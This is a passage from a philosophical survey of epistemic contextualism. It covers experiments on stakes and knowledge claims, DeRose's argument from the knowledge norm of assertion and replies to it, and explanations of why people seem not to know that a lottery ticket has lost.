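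This is strong evidence that stakes alone make little difference to how people judge Bob's claim. It is weaker evidence about DeRose's original pair of cases, which differ in more than the stakes. In DeRose's second case, his wife mentions that banks change their hours, and he says that he doesn't know. In the experiment, Bob's wife expresses the same doubt in both versions, and Bob confidently claims to know in both. Turri has found that people tend to agree with what a character says about his own knowledge, even when the stakes don't change. This tendency could make DeRose's cases look more persuasive than they should, because the speaker changes his answer. It could also hide a real effect of stakes in Bob's case, because Bob gives the same answer in both versions.

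Other researchers have asked how much evidence a person needs before he knows something. In a 2012 experiment by Pinillos, a student called Peter has to proofread an essay. When typos didn't matter much, the median answer was that he had to read it twice before he knew there were none. When they mattered a great deal, the median was five times. But Rose and colleagues cite work by Wesley Buckwalter and Jonathan Schaffer showing that the difference remains when "knows" is replaced with "believes", "guesses" or "hopes". People may simply think that Peter *has to* check more often when more depends on it.

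In *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions*, Porter and colleagues asked both kinds of question in 17 populations across 11 countries. They found no effect of stakes when they described a person's evidence and asked whether the person knew, but a clear effect when they asked how much evidence the person would need. So the conflict between the earlier studies probably comes from the questions, not from differences between participants.

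In *Much at stake in knowledge* (Dinges and Zakkou, 2021), participants imagine making a knowledge claim themselves. They are driving home with a colleague, Peter, remember visiting the bank on a Saturday three weeks ago, and say "I know the bank will be open tomorrow." Then their partner phones. Some participants read that the partner only wants them to water the plants and make dinner. Others read that it would be a disaster if the bank were closed tomorrow, because an important bill is due. A third group reads that another branch no longer opens on Saturdays and that this one has a similar sign. Peter then asks whether they stand by their claim. A second story, about proofreading, has the same structure.

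In *The Stakes Effect*, Shurakov (2025) repeated the bank experiment with 100 people in each group. He also tested a version in which Peter is the one who remembers visiting the bank, and participants decide whether to stand by their claim that Peter knows it will be open. In a further experiment, Shurakov first asked people to choose between "I know the bank will be open tomorrow" and "I don't know the bank will be open tomorrow", and continued only with those who chose the first, which removed 53 of the 450 participants. The table gives the percentages who didn't stand by the claim.

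| Story | Ordinary call | Higher stakes | Contrary evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, 2021 | 9.8 | 48 | 96.1 |
| Proofreading, 2021 | 5.9 | 24 | 58 |
| Bank, repeated in 2025 | 7 | 53 | 95 |
| Bank, about Peter's knowledge | 11 | 61 | 94 |
| Bank, after choosing "I know" | 6 | 43 | 95 |

These effects are much larger than the three percentage points that Rose and colleagues found. Peter's question about whether people stand by what they said can't be the only cause, since he also asks it after the ordinary call. However, the call about the bill also makes people think about finding the bank closed. Shurakov reports that Dinges and Zakkou tested whether people backed down because they had thought of more ways they could be wrong, and found that this explained only part of the effect.

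It is less clear what people mean when they say they don't stand by the claim. Shurakov admits that one can decline to stand by something without taking it back. A man who has just heard about the bill might say "I don't" because he no longer wants anyone to rely on him, without having decided that he didn't know. If so, the results may reflect what people are willing to vouch for more than what they think knowledge requires.

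### Plain assertions and lottery tickets

Participants in all of these experiments answered questions about knowledge, not about whether Bob may say "The bank will be open tomorrow", so the experiments don't directly test the claim that flat-out assertion requires more when the stakes are higher. The evidence for that claim is still mostly that philosophers on both sides of the debate about "know" find it obvious.

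Dinges and Zakkou's method could easily be adapted to test it. Some participants would say "I know the bank will be open tomorrow", others would say "The bank will be open tomorrow", and both groups would receive the call about the bill. If about half of each group backed down, that would be good evidence that stakes affect plain assertions, and it would suggest that the original results weren't specific to the word "know". If people backed down from "I know" but not from the plain statement, it would be harder to maintain that the two have the same standard.

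The lottery surveys didn't vary the stakes. Ebert and colleagues varied the odds but not the prize, and Turri and Friedman didn't compare a valuable ticket with a worthless one. Turri's later experiment did ask what Janice should say, but it didn't vary what she would lose by being wrong.

A suitable experiment would cross the two factors. Some participants would read about a lottery ticket and others about a newspaper score. A mistake would have serious consequences in half of each group's stories and none in the other half. Everyone would then say whether the speaker may state the result flatly. If the prize makes "It lost" improper, people should accept "It lost" in a lottery held for fun about as readily as they accept "The Bulls won" from a casual fan. DeRose would expect them to accept "The Bulls won" but still object to "It lost".

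## Do shifting standards for assertion show that "know" shifts too?

Contextualists support their view with pairs of cases like the two conversations about the bank. In one, a man says he knows the bank will be open on Saturday. In the other, with the same evidence but more at stake, he says he doesn't know. Contextualists think both remarks are true. Many invariantists reply that one of them is false and seems true only because it is the proper thing to say. In *Assertion, Knowledge, and Context* (2002), DeRose argued that this reply in fact supports contextualism, because if people may assert all and only what they know, and stakes affect what they may assert, then "know" must be sensitive to context too.

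### Explaining away what seems true or false

A *warranted-assertability manoeuvre* explains why a true statement seems false, or a false one seems true, by appealing to whether the statement would be proper to assert. Suppose someone who can see Ann in the kitchen says "Ann may be in the kitchen." This sounds false, but arguably it is true and only misleading, because the speaker could have said that Ann is in the kitchen.

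Larkin's *Assertion, Knowledge, and Invariant Standards* describes two ways to apply the manoeuvre to the bank cases. A "Moorean" invariantist, who thinks that knowledge is fairly easy to come by, can say that the man knows in both cases and that, when the cheque might bounce, "I know it'll be open" seems false only because he shouldn't say it. A "Cartesian" invariantist, who thinks that knowledge requires a great deal, can say that the man knows in neither case and that, when the errand is trivial, his "I know" seems true only because it is a proper thing to say.

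DeRose objects that careless use of the manoeuvre could protect almost any theory. Turri illustrates this in *Epistemic Invariantism and Speech Act Contextualism* with the theory that knowing something is just believing it. It sounds false to say that a man who believes the earth is flat knows that it is. A defender could reply that the statement is true but misleadingly suggests that his belief is correct and well founded.

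DeRose therefore argues that a good manoeuvre should rely on general rules of conversation, not on a rule invented for one word. It should explain why a statement seems false by pointing to something false that the statement conveys. It works best when the opposite statement seems false too, as in Ann's case, where "It's not true that Ann may be in the kitchen" sounds even worse. Since the two statements can't both be false, one of our impressions must be mistaken.

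The high-stakes bank case doesn't fit this last condition well, because "I don't know" seems true there. So a Moorean invariantist has to explain both why "I know" seems false and why the man can properly say "I don't know", which is false on her view. Larkin thinks "I don't know" seems true simply because "I know" seems false. But in Ann's case a true statement seems false and its denial doesn't seem true, so we still have to explain how the bank case differs.

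### The generality objection

One version of the manoeuvre satisfies DeRose's demand for general rules. "It'll be open tomorrow" also becomes improper when the cheque might bounce, because the speaker isn't well enough placed to assert it, given how much depends on it. Nobody thinks the sentence has changed its meaning. "I know it'll be open tomorrow" entails "It'll be open tomorrow", so anyone who isn't well enough placed to say the plain sentence isn't well enough placed to claim to know it either. We can therefore explain why the man stops saying "I know" without supposing that "know" has shifted.

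DeRose calls this the *generality objection* and grants that it has force. It applies to anything a speaker might claim to know, and it relies only on the rule that people should be in a good enough position to assert what they do.

The objection doesn't yet explain why the man then says "I don't know". Turri suggests, on the objector's behalf, that this may be the only way to avoid giving a false impression that could have serious consequences. But the man could avoid it just as well by saying "I think so, but I'd better make sure", without denying something he knows.

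### DeRose's argument

DeRose answers the generality objection by asking what "well enough placed" means. He thinks it means knowing, and argues as follows.

1. A person is well enough placed to assert P if and only if she knows P.
2. How well placed she must be to assert P varies with the context.
3. So how well placed she must be for "I know that P" to be true also varies with the context.

Suppose we can rank epistemic positions from weaker to stronger. Let *a*(C) be the weakest position from which one may assert P in context C, and let *k*(C) be the weakest position that makes "I know that P" true there, assuming that P is true. According to step 1, *a*(C) = *k*(C) in every context. According to step 2,

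*a*(low stakes) < *a*(high stakes),

and it follows that

*k*(low stakes) < *k*(high stakes).

The man's visit to the bank two weeks ago is enough to meet the low-stakes standard but not the high-stakes one. He therefore speaks truly when he says "I know" in the low-stakes case and "I don't know" in the high-stakes case.

Invariantists who use the generality objection have already accepted step 2. They can't easily explain that step away with another warranted-assertability manoeuvre, because it is a claim about what people may assert. DeRose concludes that nobody can credibly accept the link in step 1 between knowledge and assertion without also accepting contextualism.

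Step 1 is stronger than the knowledge norm, which makes knowledge necessary but not sufficient for proper assertion. Under that norm, *a*(C) must be at least as high as *k*(C) but can be higher, so high stakes could raise the standard for assertion while the standard for "know" stays the same. The man would then know in both cases that the bank will be open, but would need something better than knowledge to say so when the cheque might bounce. Larkin considers this point devastating to the argument as it stands, but prefers a different objection.

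DeRose adds that the knowledge norm is the only rule about how well placed a speaker must be, which gives him the "if" as well as the "only if". Leite (2007), in *How to Link Assertion and Knowledge Without Going Contextualist*, notes that DeRose takes this from Williamson without explicitly defending it. Joseph Shieber rejects both halves of step 1. He argues that knowing something isn't enough to license asserting it, and that it isn't required either, partly on the basis of Robert Stalnaker's account of assertion, on which a speaker proposes that everyone in the conversation take something for granted. If Shieber is right, the standards for "know" can be higher or lower than the standards for assertion, and the argument fails regardless of how rising stakes affect assertability.

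The argument can't rely instead on the weaker idea that people represent themselves as knowing what they assert. DeRose thinks that to avoid representing themselves falsely, speakers should assert only what they know. But Leite points out that this bears on whether their evidence is good enough only if good enough evidence rules out conveying anything false. That requirement seems too strict if speakers merely imply that they know, since a speaker may have excellent evidence for what she says and still imply something false.

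### Whose context sets the standard?

Thomas Blackson objected in 2004 that contextualism doesn't follow from the argument's two premises, even if both are true. They show at most that the standard for "I know" varies. When someone says "I know", the speaker is also the person whose knowledge is in question, so we can't tell whether the standard depends on her situation as the speaker or as the knower.

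To separate the two views, suppose two strangers with no money to deposit are discussing the man with the cheque. According to contextualism, they may speak truly when they say "He knows it'll be open", even though he also speaks truly when he says "I don't know". According to subject-sensitive invariantism, whether he knows depends on his cheque, no matter who is talking about him, so if he is right, the strangers are wrong. Steps 1 and 2 favour neither view, because they concern only what speakers may assert and what they themselves know.

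Brown (2005), in *Adapt or Die*, likewise argues that DeRose hasn't ruled out subject-sensitive invariantism. In 2004 DeRose replied to Blackson that he had long assumed such a view couldn't be right, and explained why he found it unpromising. He claims less for the argument in *The Case for Contextualism* (2009). According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he added two pages saying, in effect, that if we can rule out subject-sensitive invariantism, the knowledge norm supports contextualism over classic invariantism, on which nobody's stakes affect the standard. He tries to rule out subject-sensitive invariantism separately, in the book's final chapters.

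The reviewer thinks the argument most naturally supports subject-sensitive invariantism. If what a person may assert depends on her practical situation, and she may assert exactly what she knows, then what she knows depends on her practical situation. This conclusion is about what the person knows, not about whether the word "know" shifts.

Contextualists also have trouble stating the knowledge norm. If a philosopher in a relaxed seminar says "People should assert only what they know", contextualists think her word "know" expresses the seminar's relaxed standard. She would be holding every speaker to that standard, including the man with the cheque, and the norm would no longer explain why he needs better evidence than usual. DeRose avoids this by mentioning the standard explicitly. In his 2009 version, quoted in Montminy and Skolits's *Defending the Coherence of Contextualism* (2014), a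 speaker is well enough placed to assert something if and only if she knows it by the standards for knowledge in place when she asserts it. An invariantist can accept this wording and add that the standards in place are always the same.

### Breaking the rule without being at fault

Leite accepts, for the sake of argument, that knowledge is the only norm of assertion. He objects that steps 1 and 2 concern different kinds of propriety. In a warranted-assertability manoeuvre, people explain why a false statement seems true by pointing out that it is proper to assert, so a false statement must be able to be proper in this sense. But a false statement can never satisfy the knowledge norm, because nobody can know something false.

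DeRose could set truth aside and consider only the other things that knowledge requires, such as good evidence. Leite thinks this doesn't remove the ambiguity. He calls an assertion *epistemically acceptable* in a conversation if it would be out of place there to criticise the speaker's evidence, for instance by saying "But you don't know that!" An assertion can be acceptable in this sense and still break the norm, because people sometimes have no reason to insist on it.

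Leite imagines drinking with friends in a back yard before the 2004 American election. Somebody asks who will win, and he says "Kerry," because the voters are tired of Bush. His friends may disagree, but it would be silly for them to object that he doesn't know. If his six-year-old son asked the same question and really wanted to know, Leite should say that he doesn't know, but thinks Kerry will win. His evidence is the same in both conversations, so what he can acceptably assert does vary. But nobody in the yard thinks he knows that Kerry will win, and they don't care whether he does.

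He compares this with playing chess with his son. The boy may touch a piece without moving it, take back bad moves, and even rewind the game to escape a checkmate. He is still playing chess, and the rules haven't changed, but it would be pointless to hold him to them. Sometimes the father starts without his queen, which is more than the rules require. So players can have good reasons to be stricter or more lenient than the rules without changing them.

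Williamson had said something similar about assertions that "come cheap". He also imagines someone shouting "There's your train!" because her friend has moments to catch it, though she knows that it is only probably the right train. We excuse these speakers because catching the train or enjoying the conversation matters more than following the rule. We can't excuse them as we would someone who mistakes a film crew's foam for snow, because they don't mistakenly think that they know.

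The distinction is plausible for another reason. If every acceptable assertion satisfied the knowledge norm, we could refute scepticism just by pointing out that people sometimes make acceptable assertions, and so know things. Leite thinks this argument is too quick, because even a sceptic can admit that it is often fine to say that the shops are open.

It is less clear that he has explained the bank cases. He suggests that in relaxed conversations people accept assertions from speakers who come close enough to knowing, and that high stakes can make them insist on knowledge. On this account the man doesn't know in either case, because he couldn't rule out a change of hours. But in the low-stakes case he also says "I *know* it'll be open", and this seems true. The bank case therefore differs from the election case, where "I know Kerry will win" would sound false however relaxed the conversation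 in the yard was.

A contextualist could use this difference to argue that only some variation in assertability comes with variation in "know". She would then need evidence that people's judgements about knowledge vary between the bank cases. In the experiment by Rose and colleagues, most people said that Bob's claim to know was true whether the stakes were high or low, and the stakes made very little difference to their answers. This result is awkward for her, and equally awkward for an invariantist who thinks that Bob knows in neither case.

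### Conveying too much

Brown also argues that classic invariantists can explain why assertability varies. According to Black (2005), in *Classic Invariantism, Relevance, and Warranted Assertability Manœuvres*, Brown thinks that the knowledge norm cannot be the only rule about a speaker's position unless we understand "warranted" more narrowly than DeRose does in step 2. An assertion that meets the norm can still be unwarranted in the wider sense because it conveys something false.

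She applies this to the bank case. When the man's wife mentions the cheque and the possibility of new opening hours, what matters to the conversation is whether he can rule out even unlikely errors. If he answered "I know it'll be open", his wife would take him to mean that he can, since otherwise his answer would be irrelevant. He can't, so he shouldn't say that he knows, even though he does.

Black accepts that the argument for contextualism fails but thinks this explanation needs repair. On a common view, knowing something requires ruling out all the *relevant* ways one might be wrong. If a change of hours has become relevant, the man doesn't know after all. Black therefore borrows a distinction from Patrick Rysiew between possibilities one must rule out to know and possibilities that are merely *salient*, because somebody has mentioned them or has them in mind. The man can rule out the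 relevant possibilities but not all the salient ones. When he says "I know", he suggests that he can rule out the salient ones too.

Even so, it is odd to call his answer irrelevant. His wife wants to find out whether the bank will be open, and "I know it'll be open" addresses that. An irrelevant answer would be more like adding, in reply to "Is John taller than Fred?", that it is unseasonably cool in Los Angeles. Black suggests that the man's answer is improper because it is stronger than the conversation requires, though still relevant. But this explanation must also cover the plain "It'll be open", which is just as improper when the cheque might bounce. It is hard to see how the shortest possible answer to his wife's question could give her too much information.

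Larkin's explanation covers plain statements from the start. He proposes the rule that one should assert only what one is willing to act on. When little is at stake, a man who says "It'll be open" implies that he would risk a wasted trip. When the cheque might bounce, he implies that he would risk financial disaster. He wouldn't, so the assertion is improper, even though the rule hasn't changed. Larkin concludes that the standards for assertion don't vary, so step 2 is false.

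This seems to aim at the wrong step. The rule "Take enough water for the walk" is the same on every walk, but a longer walk requires more water. Similarly, a sensible person needs better evidence to be willing to risk a disaster than to risk a wasted trip. If so, how well placed someone must be to assert something does vary, and step 2 requires only that. Larkin's explanation is a bigger problem for step 1, because it makes willingness to act a further condition on proper assertion. A person could then know that the bank will be open but not be entitled to say so.

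### Guesses, assertions and guarantees

Turri accepts that a person is well enough placed to assert something if and only if she knows it, but he denies that the standard for assertion varies. He thinks the context instead affects what kind of speech act a person performs by uttering a sentence.

He describes two conversations about a locked door. In one, a family is walking to a postbox within sight of the house. The wife asks whether the door is locked, and the husband says "Yes, it's locked. I remember turning the key and feeling it click." When she says that he may be mistaken, he repeats "It's locked." In the other, they are driving off for a week's holiday, and there have been several burglaries nearby. She reminds him how terrible it would be to come home to a ransacked house, mentions that the bolt occasionally clicks without locking, and asks again. This time he says "I think it's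 locked, but I'd better go back and check."

DeRose would say that the husband needs better evidence to assert that the door is locked when they are leaving for a week. According to Turri, the husband knows throughout that it is locked and could properly *assert* it, but after his wife's speech, saying "It's locked" would amount to a *guarantee*. Guesses, conjectures, assertions and guarantees all aim at truth, but each puts more of the speaker's credibility at risk than the one before, and so requires better evidence. Turri compares them to moves in a game that require a deposit, with none for a guess and a large one for a guarantee. He suggests that a person may guarantee something only if she knows that she knows it.

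Other cases in which the context changes the speech act are easy to find. Elaine tells her friends not to say they will come to her party unless they absolutely promise to. If Sally answers "I'll come to your party" and adds "And I'll bring guacamole," she has promised to come but not to bring guacamole. Her friends understand this without being told. Similarly, a witness under oath swears to what she tells the prosecutor about the crime, but not to "I cannot hear you."

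Turri argues that we can explain why the husband hedges without supposing that he has stopped knowing, even if a guarantee is just an emphatic assertion. The standard for assertion would then vary, at least between ordinary and emphatic assertions, but the husband would hedge because an emphatic assertion requires more than knowledge.

A more serious gap is that the husband, unlike the man with the cheque, never says "I don't know". If raising the stakes turns plain statements into guarantees, the man with the cheque seems to guarantee that he doesn't know, which is false on Turri's view. Turri suggests that when the plain sentence becomes a guarantee, "I think it's locked" becomes an ordinary assertion, so the husband still asserts what he knows. This makes "I think so" a better answer for an invariantist than "No, I don't know", but people seem able to give either.

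Contextualists may also need speech acts to vary. DeRose's 2009 norm lets a contextualist giving a seminar on scepticism assert only what she knows by the seminar's standards, which may be extremely high. She wants to say that an ordinary speaker who says "I know I have hands" speaks truly, which entails that the speaker has hands. To assert this, if closure holds, she must know by the seminar's standards that the speaker has hands. But on her own view, nobody knows such things by those standards. The norm DeRose uses to argue for contextualism therefore seems to prevent contextualists from asserting their view.

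Montminy and Skolits reply partly by denying that a philosopher defending a controversial view asserts it. They think she puts it forward with more force than a conjecture but less than an assertion, which is why "How do you know?" is an odd question to ask someone defending a theory of free will. This reasonably describes how philosophers talk in seminars. But a contextualist who accepts it agrees with Turri that someone can say a plain sentence without asserting it, and so can't simply assume that "It's locked" is an assertion when the family is leaving for a week.

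### Replacing knowledge in the argument

In *Contextualism and Warranted Assertion*, Stone accepts that assertability varies and that the argument is valid, but avoids its conclusion by rejecting the knowledge norm. On his rival norm, when someone has a decision to make, a speaker may assert something if she reasonably believes it on grounds that make it likely enough to act on prudently. When there is nothing to decide and little at stake, a reasonable belief can be enough. High stakes therefore affect assertion directly, and the standard for "know" needn't change.

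Stone says that "It's locked, but I don't know that it is" sounds wrong because "I don't know" usually expresses a doubt that matters to what people are about to do. He thinks the contradiction disappears if the speaker makes clear that she has no such doubt. In his example, a friend who wants to borrow money says that he has bought Stone a lottery ticket. Stone grants that he doesn't know the ticket will lose, since any ticket might win, but points out that its chance of winning is one in five billion and concludes, "Face it. I'm going to lose the lottery."

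This sounds natural, although he denies that he knows in one sentence and asserts that he will lose in another. But "I'm going to lose, but I don't know that I am" sounds bad even at those odds. The norm also lets a player in a lottery with no prize say "It lost" because of the odds, which DeRose thinks is wrong. Blocking the argument in this way therefore means giving up the judgement about lotteries that made the knowledge norm attractive.

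Vollet blocks DeRose's argument without giving up that judgement. If speakers should assert only what is certain, the variation in assertability suggests that the standard for "certain" varies, and Vollet thinks there are better reasons to believe this about "certain" than about "know". The man might know in both cases that the bank will be open, although this is certain only by the low-stakes standard. DeRose's reasoning has the same form whichever word we use, so we can't use it to determine which word is context-sensitive until we have settled the norm of assertion. Greenough considers the possibility that there is no single norm, because which norm applies is itself relative.

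### What follows for lottery tickets

DeRose needs cases in which the same evidence is good enough to assert something in one conversation but not in another. The odds on a lottery ticket don't provide one, if he is right that players can't say "It lost" even when there is no prize. If a person may assert exactly what she knows, "I know it lost" would then be false whether the stakes are high or low. Classic invariantists would say the same.

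The lottery case gives some support to step 1, but only to the claim that one must know what one asserts. It can't show that knowing something is enough to justify asserting it, because the ticket-holder apparently doesn't know that she has lost.

The lottery also makes it harder to say what "well placed" means. In a casual conversation, a newspaper reader may say that the Bulls won, but a ticket-holder may not say, on the odds alone, that she lost. If a single standard applies to both, the reader must be in the stronger position. Yet when a lot is at stake, it seems wiser to rely on the odds. Suppose someone has to stake a $400,000 house on one of these claims. If her ticket is one of 20 million, betting that it lost has an expected cost of two cents. If the newspaper gets one score in 10,000 wrong, betting on the score has an expected cost of $40. So ranking evidence by risk of error explains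 why people hedge when the stakes are high, but it puts the odds above the newspaper, which is the reverse of the ranking needed to explain the lottery judgement. A contextualist could appeal to sensitivity, but would then have to explain how it combines with the risk of error.

Some people think that the lottery judgement does vary, because Lucy may tell Miriam, "You're not going to win the lottery!" If this is a proper assertion and step 1 is true, then Lucy knows that Miriam will lose. But she can readily admit that she doesn't know. A contextualist could say that Lucy knew by the standard that applied when she first spoke, and that mentioning knowledge raised the standard. But Lucy can then repeat that Miriam isn't going to win, which she shouldn't be able to do if the standard for assertion had risen with the standard for "know".

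## How do contextualists explain the lottery case?

Contextualists have to state the knowledge norm in terms of the speaker's own context, so that a speaker may assert P only if she could truly say "I know P" in the same conversation. According to Montminy and Skolits, both Stewart Cohen and DeRose accept a norm of this kind.

To explain why a ticket-holder can't say "It lost", a contextualist therefore has to explain why "I know it lost" would be false if she said it. High stakes can't be the reason if the assertion still sounds wrong in a lottery with no prize. Cohen, David Lewis and DeRose each suggest something other than stakes that makes the standard for knowledge too high for her to meet.

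### Reasons that call attention to error

In *How to Be a Fallibilist* (1988), Cohen thinks that a person can know something despite some chance that she is wrong, as long as the ways she could be wrong aren't relevant. But when a chance of error is salient, people become reluctant to say that she knows. The ticket-holder's reason for thinking she has lost is that *n* − 1 of the *n* tickets lost, and stating this reason calls attention to the one ticket that won. Saying "It's in the paper" doesn't call attention to misprints in the same way. The ticket-holder can still say "It probably lost", because she can know that even if she might have won.

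DeRose's conversation about misprints counts against this, because the newspaper reader can still say "Yes, they won" after both speakers have discussed the chance of error. If asked whether she *knows* that the Bulls won, she can answer, "Yes, I do. They beat the Knicks 95–83." But she still couldn't say that her lottery ticket had lost, even if they had been agreeing that the chance of winning was too low to be worth considering. DeRose adds that the reader may privately be thinking about past misprints when somebody asks her for the score. The person asking doesn't need to hear about these thoughts, and a plain "Yes" serves him just as well.

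Baumann (2004), in *Lotteries and Contexts*, points out that both salience and the chance of error come in degrees. Someone might be vividly aware of a one in ten chance and only faintly aware of a one in two million chance, so Cohen should expect the standard to rise much further in the first case. Baumann then imagines a ticket that is less likely to win than the world is to end in the next five minutes. He sees no reason why merely noticing a chance that small should raise the standard too high to meet. The surveys support Cohen here, since participants were about as reluctant to ascribe knowledge at one chance in 10⁸⁰ as in a local raffle, but he still has to explain why the size of the chance doesn't matter.

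Baumann also finds it hard to combine this account with Cohen's view that people can know things without being certain of them. If noticing that one might be wrong were enough to make "I know" false, nobody could truly say "I know this, although there's a small chance I'm wrong." When people think about their own fallibility in everyday conversations, they don't usually stop claiming to know things.

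A better version of the idea would depend on the structure of a lottery as well as its odds. Benton suggests that anyone who understands what a lottery is understands that each ticket is about as likely to win as any other. The possibility that a particular ticket won is therefore salient as soon as people discuss that ticket. Talking about a basketball score doesn't make people think of a set of equally likely results. This explains why the reader in DeRose's conversation can say that the Bulls won, but contextualists still need to explain why equal chances should matter so much more than the chance of a misprint.

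### Lewis's rules

Lewis (1996), in *Elusive knowledge*, derives the ticket-holder's ignorance from general rules about which possibilities people may ignore. He says a person knows P if her evidence eliminates every possibility in which P is false. But "every" usually covers a limited range. Someone who says that every glass is empty, so it's time for another round, is ignoring most of the glasses in the world. Lewis therefore adds, "except for those possibilities that we are properly ignoring." "We" are the people discussing what she knows, which makes his view a form of contextualism.

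Lewis uses "evidence" to mean a person's perceptual experience and memory. Her evidence eliminates a possibility if she would have had different experiences or memories had that possibility been the case. Under his *Rule of Actuality*, people may never properly ignore what is actually so. Under his *Rule of Resemblance*, if they may not properly ignore one possibility, they may not properly ignore another that saliently resembles it.

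Suppose that Anna holds ticket 3 in a lottery with *n* tickets. Ticket 7 has won, but the organisers haven't announced it.

1. Anna's experience and memory would be the same whichever ticket had won, so her evidence doesn't eliminate the possibility that ticket 3 won.
2. Ticket 7 actually won, so by the Rule of Actuality nobody discussing Anna may ignore that possibility.
3. The possibility that ticket 3 won saliently resembles the possibility that ticket 7 won, so by the Rule of Resemblance they may not ignore that either.
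4. There is therefore a possibility in which "Ticket 3 lost" is false, which Anna's evidence doesn't eliminate and which people may not ignore. So "Anna knows that ticket 3 lost" is false.

The argument is the same for any number of tickets and doesn't depend on the prize, which is an advantage over an explanation based on stakes.

Lewis can also explain why Anna knows that she has lost once she hears the announcer read out "7". If ticket 3 had won and the announcer had read the result correctly, she would have heard "3", so her experience eliminates that possibility. She could still have won if the announcer had misread the number, but Lewis's *Rule of Reliability* allows people to assume that perception, memory and testimony are working properly unless another rule forbids it. The same rule explains how the newspaper reader knows that the Bulls won.

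Lewis also has a partial answer to DeRose's conversation about misprints. Under his *Rule of Attention*, people who are thinking about a possibility aren't ignoring it, however far-fetched it is. So while the two speakers are discussing misprints, the reader can't truly say that she knows the score. But Lewis thinks that people can agree to drop a possibility, and that if they talk for a while as though they were ignoring it, they will come to ignore it. Perhaps the speakers do this when one of them calls the chance of a mistake not worth considering. They can't so easily drop the possibility that Anna won, because it resembles what actually happened to ticket 7.

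The newspaper lottery is a harder test because there really is a misprinted copy, and the possibility that a reader is holding it resembles the actual situation, in which somebody else is. Lewis uses this kind of resemblance to explain why a traveller in an area full of fake barns doesn't know that he is looking at a real one. So it seems that the reader can't know that the Bulls won, although DeRose thinks she can. Lewis could reply that she would be wrong about the game only if the Bulls had also lost, which makes that possibility less like what actually happened.

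Lewis's argument requires something in the actual world that Anna's winning would resemble. Benton objects that many lotteries have no winner, and that Lewis seems committed to saying that every ticket-holder in those lotteries knows she has lost. DeRose thinks Lewis can deal with most of these lotteries. If the organisers draw a number that nobody holds, the possibility that they drew Anna's number still resembles the actual draw.

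This reply doesn't work for DeRose's machine, which picks no ball 99 times in 100. Suppose that it has picked none. People aren't allowed to ignore that possibility, but it is far more probable than the possibility that the machine picked Anna's ball, and doesn't resemble it. So the Rule of Resemblance doesn't stop them from ignoring the possibility that she won, and "Anna knows that she lost" may be true. To DeRose, though, she still doesn't seem to know. On Lewis's account, whether she knows would also depend on whether the machine had picked a ball, which neither she nor anyone discussing her could tell. They would have to hold back from saying "It lost" in case the machine had picked one.

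Lewis could fall back on the Rule of Attention, since people who ask whether Anna has won are thinking about the possibility that she has. But if he relies on that rule alone, his explanation becomes a version of Cohen's, and he needs to say why people can dismiss the chance of a misprint but not the chance that she won.

### A standard that requires sensitivity

DeRose's own explanation uses his earlier observation that the ticket-holder would believe she had lost even if she had won. Under his *Rule of Sensitivity*, when someone says that a person does or doesn't know P, the standard for knowledge tends to rise, if necessary, until her belief must be sensitive to meet it. A belief is sensitive if the person wouldn't hold it if it were false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contextualism in Epistemology* quotes the rule from DeRose's work on scepticism, where he introduced it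 to explain why people seem not to know that they aren't brains in vats, since they would believe this even if it were false.

The rule gives the right results in the cases that cause trouble for Cohen and Lewis. The reader's belief that the Bulls won is sensitive, so under the rule she can still know the score, even if she has just been discussing misprints. Anna's belief is insensitive whether or not the machine has picked a ball. These results are unsurprising, because DeRose constructed many of the cases to support the sensitivity account.

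As it stands, however, the rule applies when someone says that a person does or doesn't know something. A ticket-holder who says "It lost" hasn't mentioned knowledge. Baumann describes the standard as rising when someone asserts that her ticket has lost, and wonders whether merely thinking so would have the same effect. Extending the rule to assertions is reasonable if people who assert things represent themselves as knowing them, since "It lost" would then raise the question of what the speaker knows, even without the word "know". But DeRose needs both this extension and the contextualist norm to explain why the assertion is wrong.

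In *The Appearance of Ignorance* (2017), DeRose applies the rule to lotteries and concludes that by ordinary standards, people know they have lost. They seem not to know because asking about it usually brings in a higher standard, and by that standard they don't know.

Baumann agrees that people can know such things, and supports DeRose with an example. Havit owns 999,999 of the million tickets in a lottery, including the winner, and Nogot owns the other one. Baumann finds it very implausible that Havit can't know in advance that he will win. If Havit can know this, so can Nogot, who can then infer that he himself will lose. But Nogot's evidence would be no worse if 999,999 different people owned the other tickets, so the holder of a losing ticket in an ordinary lottery should also be able to know that she will lose. Someone who is sure that she can't know this could reverse the argument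 and conclude that Havit doesn't know he will win. That conclusion is harder to accept than the claim that an ordinary ticket-holder doesn't know she will lose, and this may be enough for Baumann's argument.

Baumann explains why newspapers print lottery results even if nearly all the ticket-holders already know that they have lost. He says that knowing something isn't always a good reason to stop checking. A person may want to be more certain, especially when the prize is large and checking is easy. He thinks that high stakes affect when someone should stop checking, but not whether she knows. In the usual contextualist treatment of the bank cases, by contrast, high stakes help to make "I know" false.

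DeRose's view also offers an explanation of the survey results. Participants who said that Ellen didn't know her ticket had lost may have been speaking truly, because the question raised the standard. But this makes the view harder to test, since researchers can't ask people whether Ellen knows without raising the standard. About half of Turri and Friedman's participants said that Abigail knew the number on her banknote wouldn't win the lottery, although her belief was insensitive and they had been asked the same sort of question. DeRose treats the rule as a default that other features of a conversation can override, so he could say that something overrode it for these participants, but he would have to say what it was, or he would only be protecting the rule.

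One can also accept the role of sensitivity without accepting contextualism. McKenna disputes DeRose's claim that explaining why people seem not to know requires a contextualist account of "know". An invariantist could say that people tend to deny knowledge when a belief is insensitive, and that they are wrong to do so in the lottery case. Contextualists hold instead that these denials are true when people make them.

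### "I can't afford a safari"

A change of standard might also solve the problem about closure. Suppose that Anna has a modest salary and a ticket in last night's $5 million lottery, but hasn't seen the result. A colleague who knows nothing about the ticket asks if she would like to go on safari this year. "I can't afford it," she says. This is a proper flat-out assertion. Yet if she had won, she could afford a safari, so it seems to follow that she has lost the lottery, which she apparently can't assert.

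According to a contextualist who accepts closure, the standard for knowledge is low when Anna answers her colleague. By that standard she knows that she can't afford a safari, and if she deduced that she had lost the lottery, she would know that too. Then the colleague notices the ticket in her purse and asks whether it won. If this raises the standard, Anna no longer counts as knowing either that she has lost or that she can't afford a safari, and she should now say "Not unless I've won." Closure holds by each standard. It seems to fail only if we combine "Anna knows that she can't afford a safari", which was true before the colleague's question, with "Anna doesn't know that she has lost", which is true after it. This is like inferring that a boy has grown because he was short for a basketball player yesterday and is tall for his class today.

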